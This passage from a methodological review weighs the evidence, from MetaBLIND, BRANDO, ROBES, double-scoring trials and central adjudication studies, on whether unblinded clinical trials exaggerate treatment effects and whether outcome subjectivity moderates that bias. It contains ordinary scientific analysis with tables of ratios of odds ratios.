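| Patients | Patient-reported | Detection and performance | 18 (132) | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Reported by blinded observers | Performance | 14 (95) | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
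| Healthcare providers | Healthcare providers' decisions | Detection and performance | 29 (173) | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Healthcare providers | Assessed by blinded observers or patients | Performance | 13 (91) | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
| Outcome assessors | Subjective, observer-reported | Detection | 46 (397) | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

None of the five estimates shows an average bias, but the intervals are wide. In the heart failure trial, 40 of 100 patients on the drug and 50 of 100 without it failed to improve. If unblinded assessors changed the odds ratio by an amount within the last interval in the table, they could record anywhere from 36 to 44 failures on the drug instead of 40. For unblinded patients reporting their own outcomes, the range is 29 to 47. The data are therefore consistent with a large bias in patient-reported outcomes, in either direction.

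The estimate for unblinded assessors is more informative. Its interval excludes the RORs of 0.75 and 0.78 that Wood and colleagues and BRANDO found for subjective outcomes, although those figures describe a lack of double blinding rather than unblinded assessors alone. MetaBLIND also compared trials described as double-blind with all others, as the earlier studies had. For subjective outcomes reported by an observer, the ROR was 1.11 (0.86 to 1.44), so the different definition of blinding does not explain why MetaBLIND's results differ from BRANDO's. The type of outcome might explain part of the difference, because BRANDO's subjective group also includes patient-reported outcomes such as pain, for which MetaBLIND's double-blind comparison gave an ROR of 0.89 (0.57 to 1.40).

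MetaBLIND is much weaker evidence on the moderator claim itself. For objective outcomes, mostly deaths, the ROR for unblinded assessors was 0.94 (0.61 to 1.26). The table below applies the same rough test to all four studies:

| Study | ROR, subjective outcomes | ROR, objective outcomes | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 0.75 (0.61 to 0.93) | 1.01 (0.92 to 1.10), all objective | 0.74 (0.59 to 0.93) |
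| BRANDO | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.92) | 0.92 (0.80 to 1.04), deaths | 0.85 (0.68 to 1.05) |
| ROBES | 0.83 (0.73 to 0.93) | 0.83 (0.72 to 0.97), deaths | 1.00 (0.83 to 1.21) |
| MetaBLIND, assessors only | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) | 0.94 (0.61 to 1.26), mostly deaths | 1.07 (0.72 to 1.60) |

A ratio below 1 supports the claim that lack of blinding biases subjective outcomes more than objective ones. Only Wood and colleagues' interval excludes 1, and MetaBLIND's interval is wide enough to include every other study's estimate.

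Moustgaard and colleagues did not expect their result, and they offer three possible explanations: blinding may matter less, on average, than researchers believe; comparisons between trials may be an unreliable way to measure its effect; or the estimates may be too imprecise. Moustgaard and colleagues do not choose among these explanations, and they advise trialists to keep blinding where they can until someone has replicated the study.

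Imprecision could explain the results on patients, but it explains the result on assessors less well, because the interval there excludes an average exaggeration of more than 14%. Strong biases in opposite directions could also produce an average near 1, but κ should then be large. MetaBLIND's estimate of κ for unblinded assessors was 0.05 (0.01 to 0.22), well below BRANDO's 0.37 for subjective outcomes. Moustgaard and colleagues are cautious about their estimates of variability because a different statistical model suggested that results might vary less among unblinded trials than among blinded ones.

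### The weakness of the patient-reported data

The most specific criticism of MetaBLIND concerns its result for patient-reported outcomes. Critics found that 68 of the 132 trials behind this result tested how well people recalled information. These tests count as patient-reported because patients supply the answers, but the answers are right or wrong. Hoping that a treatment works can change a pain rating far more easily than it can help someone remember a fact. About half the trials therefore provide little evidence about the outcomes for which patient blinding seems most important.

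The critics also found that in 17 of the 18 meta-analyses, either the blinded or the unblinded group contained no more than two trials. When a group is that small, a difference in one trial, such as an unusual dose or sicker patients, can be mistaken for an effect of blinding. It was also unclear whether several key trials were blinded.

MetaBLIND's estimate for unblinded patients is fragile. When Moustgaard and colleagues excluded the trials with unclear blinding, which cut the analysis from 132 trials to 116, the ROR moved from 0.91 to 1.10 (0.72 to 1.69). The same exclusion left the ROR for unblinded assessors at 1.01. The criticism therefore undermines the finding on patients much more than the finding on assessors, which is based on three times as many trials and a more even split between blinded and unblinded ones.

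### Outcomes that measure harm

Moustgaard and colleagues separately analysed outcomes that trialists had measured as possible harms of the treatment, such as allergic reactions. They compared trials described as double-blind with all others, in 20 meta-analyses containing 139 trials. The ROR was 0.64 (0.38 to 1.04), further from 1 than any other ROR in the study.

The interpretation of the ROR of 0.64 depends on how allergic reactions were coded. Moustgaard and colleagues state that an odds ratio below 1 indicates a beneficial effect, which here would be fewer reactions with the treatment. The ROR would then mean that unblinded trials make treatments look safer than double-blind trials do, as might happen if hopeful doctors overlook side effects. However, Moustgaard and colleagues do not explain how they applied this rule to harms. If they instead coded more of the expected harm as an odds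 ratio below 1, the same ROR would mean that unblinded trials find more harm, perhaps because staff who know the treatment know which side effects to look for.

The first interpretation is the natural one under the stated rule. The interval still includes 1, and the analysis does not separate subjective from objective harms, so it cannot show whether subjectivity was responsible. Even so, the result means that MetaBLIND's reassuring averages, which come from outcomes measuring benefit, may not extend to side effects.

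### Confounding between trials

Randomisation makes the patients in the two arms of a trial comparable, but trialists choose whether to blind, so blinded and unblinded trials may differ in other ways. Any such difference can confound the comparison, because its effect can be mistaken for an effect of blinding.

Blinded trials tend to be better in other ways too. In BRANDO, the odds of being double-blind were about three times as high for trials with adequate allocation concealment as for the rest. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors were more likely to have adequate concealment and complete outcome data. Poor concealment can itself exaggerate a benefit, so this confounding pushes the ROR below 1 and makes a lack of blinding look like a larger source of bias than it is.

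Adjusting for measured flaws in the trials changes the estimates little. In ROBES, adjusting for randomisation, concealment and missing data moved the overall ROR from 0.87 to 0.88. BRANDO's adjusted estimates were similar to the originals or slightly closer to 1. MetaBLIND's ROR for unblinded assessors stayed between 1.02 and 1.04 whichever factor Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted for, but they could adjust for only one at a time. These adjustments don't account for unmeasured differences between trials, and Savović and colleagues warn in the journal version of BRANDO that other features of trial design may confound its findings.

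Confounding can also hide a real bias. Pragmatic trials test a treatment under everyday conditions, with a broad mix of patients and little control over whether people take it. Moustgaard and colleagues note that these trials may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits. Lack of blinding could then exaggerate the benefit in a pragmatic trial without making it larger than the benefit in a tightly controlled blinded trial, which would move the ROR towards 1. Unfavourable results may also go unreported more often in blinded trials, which would make the published results look better and again move the ROR towards 1. Reviewers would have the same effect if they were more willing to pool blinded and unblinded trials when the results agree.

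Detection bias can hardly affect deaths, so an ROR for deaths that differs from 1 suggests confounding or performance bias. Dividing the ROR for subjective outcomes by the ROR for deaths, as in the table above, removes any distortion they share, but not confounding that is stronger for one type of outcome. Symptoms and deaths are also often measured in different trials, of different treatments.

Results for allocation concealment raise doubt about whether blinding explains all of the apparent moderation by outcome type. If poor concealment puts healthier patients in the treated arm, deaths should fall as well as symptoms, so Moustgaard and colleagues argue that its effect should not depend on how subjective the outcome is. Yet Wood and colleagues found an ROR for poor or unclear concealment of 0.69 for subjective outcomes and 0.91 for objective ones. The ratio of the two RORs is 0.76, with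 a rough interval of 0.62 to 0.93, almost identical to the result for blinding. Biased assessment may produce this pattern, because poorly concealed trials are often unblinded too. Alternatively, trials with subjective outcomes and weak methods may have further problems that inflate their results, in which case some of the apparent moderation has nothing to do with blinding.

### Trials with the wrong blinding label

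Researchers usually have to infer blinding from what trialists wrote, and many wrote little about it. Of the 198 trials that MetaBLIND counted as having unblinded assessors, only 18 had definite information that the assessors knew the treatment, while 160 were "probably" unblinded and 20 were unclear. Moustgaard and colleagues had planned to repeat the analyses using only trials with definite information that assessors were blinded or unblinded, but there were too few.

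If errors in labelling trials as blinded or unblinded are unrelated to the results, they push the ratio of odds ratios (ROR) towards 1, just as equal scoring errors in both arms shrink a drug's measured effect. Suppose the true ROR is 0.75, and a fifth of the trials in each group belong in the other. The log ROR shrinks to 60% of its true size, so the observed ROR is about 0.84. Blinding that fails during a trial has a similar effect, because the trial is still labelled "blinded" although the assessors know the treatment.

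Mislabelling is a particular concern in ROBES because its ratings came from many review teams with different standards. Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014), in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, found poor agreement between Cochrane reviewers' ratings of physical therapy trials and an outside panel's ratings of the same trials. Random disagreement of this kind would pull the RORs for all outcomes toward 1 and shrink any difference between subjective outcomes and deaths.

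Random errors cannot explain why the ROR for deaths was as low as 0.83, because they move an estimate towards 1, but selective rating could. A reviewer who believes that blinding matters little for deaths may rate an unblinded trial as low risk and reserve worse ratings for trials that look weak for other reasons. The comparison would then be partly between good and bad trials rather than between blinded and unblinded ones. Adjusting for the other ratings moved the ROR for deaths to 0.87 (0.73 to 1.03), which fits this explanation but is too small a change to establish it.

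## Blinded and unblinded scoring within the same trial

In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, two neurologists examined each patient at every assessment, and only one of them knew which treatment the patient was receiving. One group of patients received intravenous cyclophosphamide, which suppresses the immune system, with the steroid prednisone. A second group took cyclophosphamide by mouth with prednisone and had weekly plasma exchange, in which a machine replaces the liquid part of the blood. The placebo group received dummy drugs and sham plasma exchange. Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues report in *The impact of blinding on the results* (2001, first published in 1994) that the blinded neurologists' scores showed no benefit from either regimen, while the unblinded neurologists' scores showed a statistically significant benefit from the plasma exchange regimen at 6,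 12 and 24 months.

Noseworthy and colleagues conclude that blinding the neurologists prevented a false positive. They also checked whether patients' beliefs about their treatment affected the outcome. Patients in the plasma exchange and placebo groups who had correctly guessed their treatment did not differ significantly from the rest in how their disease progressed.

The trial is famous but is weak evidence by itself. Hróbjartsson and colleagues, who reviewed trials with this design in 2012, point out that the false benefit was inconsistent across time points and appeared for only one of the two regimens. They reanalysed the trial by counting the patients who had worsened by at least one point on a 10-point disability scale after 12 months. The ROR was 0.81, with an interval of 0.40 to 1.61, and changing the scores of 2 of the 140 patients would have removed the bias. In trials with more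 than one treated group, they pooled those groups, which would dilute a bias confined to plasma exchange.

### What double scoring rules out

When a blinded and an unblinded assessor score the same patients, both odds ratios come from the same randomisation, treatments and care. Poor allocation concealment or an unusual mix of patients therefore cannot explain a difference between them, though either can explain a difference between blinded and unblinded trials. Performance bias cannot easily explain it either, because if extra attention from staff improves treated patients' health, both assessors see the improvement. The ROR therefore isolates the assessor's detection bias.

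The two assessments can differ in ways other than blinding. Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for five such differences: a long gap between the assessments, different types of assessor, different procedures, blinding that probably failed, and patients whom only one of the assessors saw. The people checking for these used copies of the trial reports with the relevant results blanked out. None of the 21 trials in the main analysis had a long gap, but all had at least one of the other problems. The procedures differed in 16 trials. In several wound trials, for example, a nurse who knew the treatment inspected the wound itself, while the blinded assessors saw only a photograph.

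A difference in procedure can look like observer bias. Suppose that 40 of 100 treated wounds and 50 of 100 control wounds truly fail to heal, and that the unblinded nurse scores every one correctly. The blinded assessor, working from photographs, misjudges 15% of the failures and 15% of the successes in each arm. The assessor therefore records 43 failures in the treated arm and 50 in the control arm, an odds ratio of 0.75, while the nurse's is 0.67. The ROR is 0.88, which suggests that the nurse exaggerated the benefit, although the nurse was right and the assessor's errors hid part of a real effect.

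### Yes-or-no outcomes

Trials that score patients twice are hard to find. Hróbjartsson and colleagues screened 4,035 search hits and found 25 eligible trials, only six of which had published usable figures from both assessors. They obtained data for 21 trials with 4,391 patients by writing to the trialists and searching the US Food and Drug Administration's website. Most of the trials tested surgery or another procedure, and typical outcomes were whether a wound had healed, whether a fracture had joined, or how severe a patient's angina was.

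The unblinded assessors produced the more favourable odds ratio in 15 of the 21 trials. The pooled ratio of odds ratios (ROR) was 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96), meaning that unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. RORs in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, but many trials were small, so some of that spread is chance.

The interval is wide partly because the main analysis treated the two sets of scores as independent, even though they describe the same patients. Twelve trials had enough detail to account for this pairing, and their pooled ROR was 0.76 (0.61 to 0.94), so an exaggeration of about a quarter is better supported than one of a third.

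In those 12 trials, the assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients and so disagreed on roughly one in five. Across the whole review, however, changing the assessments of only 3% of patients was enough to remove the bias in the median trial. Disagreement was more common in the treated arm, with a median rate of 28%, than in the control arm, where it was 16%.

In the treated arms, unblinded assessors recorded 421 failures where blinded assessors recorded 649, or 35% fewer. In the control arms, they recorded 563 against 686, or 18% fewer. On the whole, the unblinded assessors were thus lenient towards both groups, but more so towards treated patients. Some of this leniency may come from seeing a wound directly rather than in a photograph, but that would not obviously explain why it was about twice as large in the treated arms.

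### Rating scales

Many trials record symptoms or disability on a numerical scale, where the difference between neighbouring scores is often vague. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, found 24 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors used the same scale, and could analyse 16 of them, with 2,854 patients. The unblinded scores favoured the treatment by an extra 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40). The blinded scores put the average benefit at only 0.34 standard deviations, so the unblinded assessors exaggerated it by 68%, although the interval is wide (14% to 230%).

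Multiplying −0.23 by 1.814 and taking the exponential gives an ROR of about 0.66 (0.48 to 0.90), almost the same as the 0.64 for yes-or-no outcomes.

Seven of the 16 trials were also in the 2012 review, which weakens the agreement as independent confirmation. One of the seven is the multiple sclerosis trial, where the difference on the full disability scale was −0.16 standard deviations (−0.65 to 0.34).

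The average also depends heavily on one trial of an injected wrinkle filler. The investigators who had treated the patients assessed their faces in person, while three blinded investigators assessed photographs, and the two assessments differed by 1.10 standard deviations. A rough recalculation from the published figures for the other 15 trials gives an average of −0.13 (−0.24 to −0.02), equivalent to an ROR of about 0.79. A bias remains, but it is little more than half as large as the average across all 16 trials.

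The scale used in the wrinkle trial had an intraclass correlation of 0.87, which means that different assessors usually gave similar scores (1 would be perfect agreement). But assessors can agree and share a bias, so a well-tested scale can still give biased scores.

### Whether photographs or other differences explain the gap

Both reviews split their trials by differences that might be mistaken for an effect of blinding. Negative numbers in the last column, like RORs below 1, mean that unblinded assessors rated the treatment more favourably than blinded assessors did.

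| Comparison of the two assessments | ROR, yes-or-no outcomes | Difference in standard deviations, rating scales |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of assessor | 0.50 (0.22 to 1.10) | −0.13 (−0.27 to 0.01) |
| Different type of assessor | 0.72 (0.48 to 1.07) | −0.30 (−0.69 to 0.09) |
| Same procedure | 0.72 (0.27 to 1.92) | −0.09 (−0.24 to 0.06) |
| Different procedure | 0.61 (0.39 to 0.95) | −0.30 (−0.57 to −0.02) |
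| Blinding probably effective | 0.81 (0.50 to 1.33) | −0.19 (−0.44 to 0.06) |
| Blinding possibly ineffective | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.68) | −0.28 (−0.54 to −0.02) |
| Both assessors saw all patients | 0.70 (0.52 to 0.96) | −0.29 (−0.49 to −0.09) |
| Only one assessor saw some patients | 0.50 (0.15 to 1.76) | −0.20 (−0.46 to 0.06) |

The most worrying finding is that the bias on rating scales was small (−0.09) when both assessors used the same method and larger (−0.30) when one of them used, say, a video. Inaccurate photographs and videos would produce this pattern. However, the interval for the difference is roughly −0.52 to 0.10, so chance could also explain it, and the wrinkle trial is among those with different procedures. The effect of assessor type went in opposite directions in the two reviews, which suggests noise.

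The ROR was further from 1 in the trials where blinding may have failed (0.40) than in the other trials (0.81). This is odd, because an assessor who has worked out the treatment should score more like an unblinded colleague, which would move the ROR towards 1. The ratio of the two RORs is 0.49, with a rough interval of 0.24 to 1.01, so this difference may also be due to chance.

Only one trial, in the 2013 review, was free of all five problems. Its difference of −0.22 standard deviations is close to the review's average, but the interval of −0.61 to 0.16 is too wide to be conclusive. The evidence suggests that observer bias is real, though it is somewhat uncertain how much of the measured bias comes from differences in method.

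### Times to an event, and the 2025 update

Some trials record when an event happened, not only whether it did. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) compared unblinded and blinded hazard ratios in 11 trials with subjective outcomes and 1,969 patients. The average ratio between the two was 0.88 (0.69 to 1.12), but this average combined two groups of trials that were biased in opposite directions.

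Four of the trials compared oral and intravenous forms of the same drug for cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection. Unblinded assessors in these trials favoured the intravenous control (ratio 1.33, 0.98 to 1.82). In the other seven trials, which compared a new treatment with placebo, no treatment or an established treatment, unblinded assessors favoured the new treatment (ratio 0.73, 0.57 to 0.93). This pattern makes sense if the assessors doubted that a tablet could match an infusion. The 0.73 ratio excludes the four retinitis trials, so it describes bias in the usual kind of trial rather than in all trials.

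Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues updated this research in 2025. They searched for new trials up to 2024 and covered both yes-or-no outcomes and rating scales. They accepted trials that scored the same patients twice, and also trials that allocated patients to separate sub-trials with and without blinded assessment. They found 66 trials with 9,451 patients and could pool 43 of them, with 7,055 patients. The ROR was 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92), and filling in estimates for the 23 trials with missing data changed it little. This is the best single estimate from this method because it rests on twice as many trials as the 2012 review and its interval excludes 1.

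The within-trial ROR of 0.71 is hard to reconcile with MetaBLIND, which compared different trials and found an ROR of 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes. Dividing 0.71 by 1.01 gives 0.70, with a rough interval of 0.52 to 0.95, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Page and colleagues found a similar split in 2016. Four comparisons between trials gave a pooled ROR of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13), while the three reviews of double scoring all found exaggerated effects. Unlike MetaBLIND's estimate, the 2016 pooled ROR mixed objective and subjective outcomes.

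Confounding and mislabelled trials may hide the bias in comparisons between trials. Alternatively, trials with double scoring may be unusually prone to it. Many of them test operations and devices, and Salazar and colleagues found a stronger bias in non-drug trials (0.62, interval 0.46 to 0.84). Trialists may also add a blinded assessor because they distrust the unblinded one. But assessors who know that a colleague will score the same patients may take more care, in which case ordinary unblinded trials would be more biased.

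*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review that pooled both kinds of study, rates the evidence from comparisons within trials as moderately certain and from comparisons between trials as of low certainty. That ranking is reasonable for judging whether knowing the treatment sways assessors, but 0.71 is not a good estimate for medicine as a whole because it comes from such an unusual selection of trials.

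### Patients who know their treatment

When patients report their own outcomes, researchers cannot get both a blinded and an unblinded score of the same outcome, because the patient either knows the treatment or doesn't. Instead, they can randomise patients to a blinded or an unblinded group within one trial and measure the treatment's effect in each group.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed 12 trials of this kind, mostly of complementary medicine. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, patient-reported benefits were 0.56 standard deviations larger among unblinded patients, and the gap was wider for invasive procedures. The same conversion as before gives an ROR of about 0.36, a far stronger bias than any of the averages for assessors.

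This figure combines several effects. Unblinded patients may report more improvement than they feel, but they may also feel better because they expect to. If the unblinded control group receives nothing while the blinded control group receives a sham, the difference includes any placebo effect. The review also found that unblinded control patients dropped out more often than unblinded treated patients, so missing data may contribute. The result is therefore evidence of detection and performance bias combined. It also does not generalize easily to other fields, because patients who volunteer for a trial of complementary medicine may have stronger expectations than most patients.

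The design also needs care in recruitment. In Estonia, a blinded and an unblinded trial of hormone therapy after the menopause ran in parallel. *Results from a blind and a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel* notes that the women who took part, as well as their outcomes, may have differed between the two trials even though the target population was the same. If patients know before joining that they will be told their treatment, the two trials may attract different people, which would bring back the confounding that the design should remove.

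### Local doctors and central committees

In large trials, a blinded central committee often reviews the events that local doctors record, which produces a second set of scores. These trials are much bigger than the ones above and show almost no bias. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016) pooled 47 trials of subjective outcomes, with 275,078 patients. The ROR for local against central assessment was 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04).

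That result is weak evidence about unblinded assessors, because the local assessors were themselves blinded in 35 of the 47 trials. In 10 of the others, the committee reviewed only events that unblinded local staff had identified, which can hide bias. In the heart failure example, a committee that confirmed every failure the doctor recorded would get the same odds ratio as the doctor, so the ratio of the two would be 1 despite the bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded such trials from their 2012 review for this reason.

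A committee assessed events identified independently of unblinded local staff in only two of the 47 trials. The ROR in those two trials was 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12), compared with 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) in the 10 trials where local staff selected the events. A statistical test suggests that the selection method and the blinding of local staff matter (P = 0.03). The estimate of 0.76 is close to those from double scoring, but two trials provide very little support for it.

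Results from stroke trials are similar. Godolphin and colleagues pooled 14 trials whose outcome was stroke, alone or combined with other events, and found a ratio of 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10) between the effects from central and local assessment. They also examined three large trials individually, and in these the central committees removed a few events, in about equal numbers from each arm. They found no sign that the ratio depended on whether local staff were blinded, though only six of the 15 trials in their wider collection had unblinded staff.

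Cancer trials offer a better test because many are open-label, meaning that everyone knows which treatment each patient receives. A common outcome is progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows by a set amount, new tumours appear, or the patient dies. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared local and central assessments of this outcome in 92 reports. The local hazard ratio was 0.95 times the central one (0.91 to 0.98), which slightly exaggerated the treatment's benefit. For response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink enough, the ratio was 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09).

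Selective publication may have made those figures look better than they are. Of the reports in which both local and central reviewers had assessed progression, only 62% gave both results. Funada and colleagues sent 121 emails asking for more detail and received usable data from one trial.

*Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials* (Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues, 2023) avoids that problem by including every randomised Roche trial from 2006 to 2020 that had both assessments, whatever its result. Its ratio for progression-free survival, inverted to match the direction used here, was 0.94 (0.90 to 0.98) in open-label comparisons and 0.99 (0.93 to 1.04) in double-blind ones. The double-blind trials serve as a control because they show how far local and central readings differ when neither reader should know the treatment. Dividing the open-label ratio by the double-blind ratio gives an exaggeration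 of about 5%, with a rough interval from slightly below zero to 11%.

Lian and colleagues, who all worked for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, argue that trials could often do without central review, which is slow and expensive. Their average results support this argument better than some of the individual trials do. The central hazard ratio was more than 15% less favourable than the local one in 14 of 38 open-label comparisons, compared with 3 of 17 double-blind comparisons. Five treatments reached statistical significance only on the local assessment, and one only on the central assessment.

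Bias should be smaller in these cancer trials than in trials of wounds or wrinkles, because doctors measure tumours on scans according to fixed criteria, which leaves less to judgement. Progression-free survival also counts deaths, which both assessors record alike. Leniency applied equally to both arms of a randomised trial can cancel out when the arms are compared, but a trial without a control arm has no such comparison. This may be why *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* found inflated response rates in uncontrolled trials, while Funada and colleagues found no such effect in randomised ones.

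Central review of scans can also be biased, because scanning usually stops once the local doctor decides that a tumour has progressed. As *Exaggeration of PFS by blinded, independent, central review (BICR)* explains, a central reviewer who disagrees must then treat the patient as progression-free up to the last scan, with no later information. These patients are probably closer to real progression than most, so losing them makes the central results look too good. If unblinded doctors call progression early in the control arm, the control patients will look healthier on central review than they are, and comparing the local and central results will overstate the doctors' bias.

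### The lack of objective outcomes

Searches up to 2024 found only 66 trials that directly compared blinded and unblinded assessment. Almost none had an objective outcome, since trialists have little reason to pay a second assessor to confirm an outcome such as death. The 2012 and 2013 reviews scored outcomes for subjectivity from 1 (lowest) to 5, and neither included a trial that scored 1. Of the 43 trials that Salazar and colleagues pooled, 30 had highly subjective outcomes.

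These reviews therefore provide good evidence of bias in subjective outcomes, but no comparable estimate for hard endpoints. They could only compare more subjective outcomes with less subjective ones, and those tests were inconclusive. Having blinded and unblinded assessors both record deaths would not detect performance bias anyway, because both would count the same deaths.

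## Whether subjectivity itself explains the difference

If room for judgement causes the bias, outcomes that require more judgement should show more bias. Researchers can test this by scoring how subjective each outcome is and checking whether the ROR falls as the score rises. Moustgaard and colleagues did this in MetaBLIND, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues did it in their 2012 review of trials with double scoring.

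| Study | Subjectivity of the outcome | Size | ROR for unblinded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaBLIND | Low (1 of 3) | 15 meta-analyses | 0.94 (0.71 to 1.21) |
| MetaBLIND | Moderate (2 of 3) | 23 meta-analyses | 1.05 (0.83 to 1.38) |
| MetaBLIND | High (3 of 3) | 8 meta-analyses | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.63) |
| 2012 review | Moderate (2 or 3 of 5) | 5 trials | 0.93 (0.56 to 1.54) |
| 2012 review | High (4 or 5 of 5) | 17 trials | 0.55 (0.32 to 0.95) |

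MetaBLIND's estimates rise with subjectivity, the opposite of what the claim predicts, but the trend is weak. The ratio of the ROR for high subjectivity to the ROR for low subjectivity is 1.17, with a rough interval of 0.73 to 1.87.

The 2012 review points the other way. Its ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.93, or 0.59, with a rough interval of 0.28 to 1.24. The formal test, which used the individual scores, gave P = 0.27, so chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time. (The two groups add up to 22 trials although the review pooled 21, so one of the counts must be wrong.)

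The 2025 update had twice as many trials, which would typically have lowered P to about 0.12 if the 2012 trend were accurate. Instead, P rose to 0.53.

### How easily these tests could miss a trend

A trend is hard to detect when most outcomes are at one end of the scale, as they were in the update and in the 2012 review, where about four in five trials scored 4 or 5.

Suppose each additional point on an outcome's score multiplies the ROR by the same factor, so that the ROR falls from 1 for an outcome that scores 1, such as death, to 0.6 for an outcome that scores 5. Trials with an average score of 4.5 would then have an ROR about 0.77 times that of trials with an average score of 2.5. With the 2012 review's precision, a comparison of the two groups would detect that difference only about one time in ten.

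The scores are also a crude measure of g, the share of patients whose outcome is open to judgement. Two trials of wound healing would get the same score even if one had mostly clear cases and the other had mostly borderline ones. Random errors like these make any real trend look flatter. Disagreement between two blinded assessors of the same patients would be a better guide to g, but few trials measure it.

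A more basic problem is that more room for judgement enlarges the bias in whichever direction the assessor leans, and assessors do not all favour the same treatment. Suppose a tenth of patients have outcomes that are open to judgement in one pair of trials, and a fifth do in another pair. In each pair, one assessor wrongly records half of the open cases in the treated arm as successes, and the other does the same in the control arm. The resulting bias is 5 percentage points in each trial of the first pair and 10 in each trial of the second, but the two trials in a pair are biased in opposite directions. The average bias is therefore zero in both pairs, and a test for a trend in the average would not detect that the bias in each trial had doubled.

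If assessors' leanings vary in this way, subjectivity should make the results of unblinded trials more scattered, whether or not it changes their average. BRANDO and ROBES both found more scatter for subjective outcomes than for deaths. This evidence is less secure than it appears, though, because BRANDO's intervals for the two kinds of outcome almost coincide. Page and colleagues report that, after adjustment for the methods of randomisation and allocation concealment, the extra variation between unblinded trials (κ) was 0.24 (0.02 to 0.45) for subjective outcomes and 0.09 (0.01 to 0.44) for deaths.

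### What the tests count against

The tests are weak, but they are evidence against bias rising steeply with the degree of subjectivity among subjective outcomes. MetaBLIND's interval excludes a ratio as low as the 2012 review's 0.59. There is therefore little empirical basis for treating an unblinded depression rating, which scored 3 in MetaBLIND, as far less reliable than an unblinded breathing test, which scored 1. The 2012 review also does not show that moderately subjective outcomes are safe from bias, since its interval for them extends down to 0.56.

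*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 82 trials in 25 groups, matched on other characteristics. The ROR for trials with unblinded patients was 0.69 (0.51 to 0.92) for objective harms and 0.66 (0.45 to 0.98) for subjective harms. The ratio of the subjective ROR to the objective ROR is 0.96, with an interval of roughly 0.59 to 1.56. The figures for trials with unblinded healthcare providers were almost identical.

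The estimate for objective harms matters most, because it suggests a sizeable difference where the claim predicts little or none. Unblinded staff may look harder for some harms than for others, which would change how many they find even if a laboratory test confirms each case. Confounding could also explain the result, since the comparison is between trials. The interval is too wide to exclude a moderate effect of subjectivity, but the study provides no evidence of one.

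### The puzzle of allocation concealment

The main evidence that outcome type matters comes from comparisons between trials, and the same comparisons give an odd result for allocation concealment. In theory, poor concealment should distort all outcomes about equally, but Wood and colleagues found a stronger effect for subjective outcomes (an ROR of 0.69) than for objective ones (0.91). Sterne (2012), one of Wood's co-authors, reports that the 0.69 figure compares 222 trials with poor or unclear concealment to 98 well-concealed ones, across 40 meta-analyses.

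Later studies found the same pattern. When Page and colleagues pooled the available studies, the ROR for poor or unclear concealment was 0.80 (0.71 to 0.90) for subjective outcomes, 1.02 for deaths and 1.03 for other objective outcomes.

The theory could be wrong, because doctors might steer patients by traits that predict symptoms better than survival, such as motivation or a cheerful manner. Still, the difference is large enough to need another explanation. In BRANDO, adjusting for double blinding and the method of randomisation did not shrink the difference, as it should have if the cause were that poorly concealed trials are often unblinded too. The ratio of the concealment ROR for subjective outcomes to that for deaths was 0.87 before adjustment and 0.80 afterwards, with a rough interval of 0.60 to 1.05.

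That adjustment relies on the label "double-blind", which is often wrong or vague, so biased assessment could still be part of the explanation. If other faults in careless trials with subjective outcomes were the cause, other signs of carelessness should show the same pattern, but in BRANDO they do not. The adjusted RORs for a poor or unclear method of randomisation were 0.88 for subjective outcomes and 0.86 for deaths, and those for high dropout were 1.03 and 1.07.

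Both explanations involve confounding. The ROR for poor concealment may include the effects of unblinded assessment or of some unmeasured fault, and the ROR for blinding may be confounded in the same way. BRANDO's contrast for blinding remains after adjustment for concealment and the method of randomisation, with RORs of 0.77 for subjective outcomes and 1.07 for deaths. However, the ratio of the two, 0.72, has a rough interval of 0.49 to 1.06, which includes 1, and the adjustment cannot account for unrecorded faults.

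In MetaBLIND, poor concealment predicted inflated results better than unblinded assessment did, even for outcomes that depend on the assessor's judgement. Among trials with subjective outcomes reported by an observer, Moustgaard and colleagues found an ROR of 0.88 (0.76 to 1.02) for poor or unclear concealment, compared with 1.01 for unblinded assessors.

The type of treatment may also matter. In a study of osteoarthritis trials, Page and colleagues report that poor concealment was associated with an extra benefit of 0.52 standard deviations in trials of complementary medicine, but only 0.01 in other trials. All the trials had subjective outcomes, so subjectivity cannot explain the difference.

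### Other features that might matter more

The best evidence for a rival moderator is about which treatment the assessor expects to do better. All 11 trials in Hróbjartsson and colleagues' 2014 review of time-to-event outcomes had subjective outcomes, but the bias in the four eye infection trials ran in the opposite direction to that in the other seven. Dividing the ratio for the seven (0.73) by the ratio for the four (1.33) gives 0.55, with a rough interval of 0.37 to 0.81, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the four trials all concerned the same disease and the same kind of comparison, so something else about them might explain the difference.

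The direction of the assessor's preference also affects the averages. The 2012 review included one of these eye trials, in which the bias favoured the control. When Hróbjartsson and colleagues reversed the direction for that trial, to measure bias towards the arm the assessor probably preferred, the pooled ROR moved from 0.64 to 0.57 (0.39 to 0.84).

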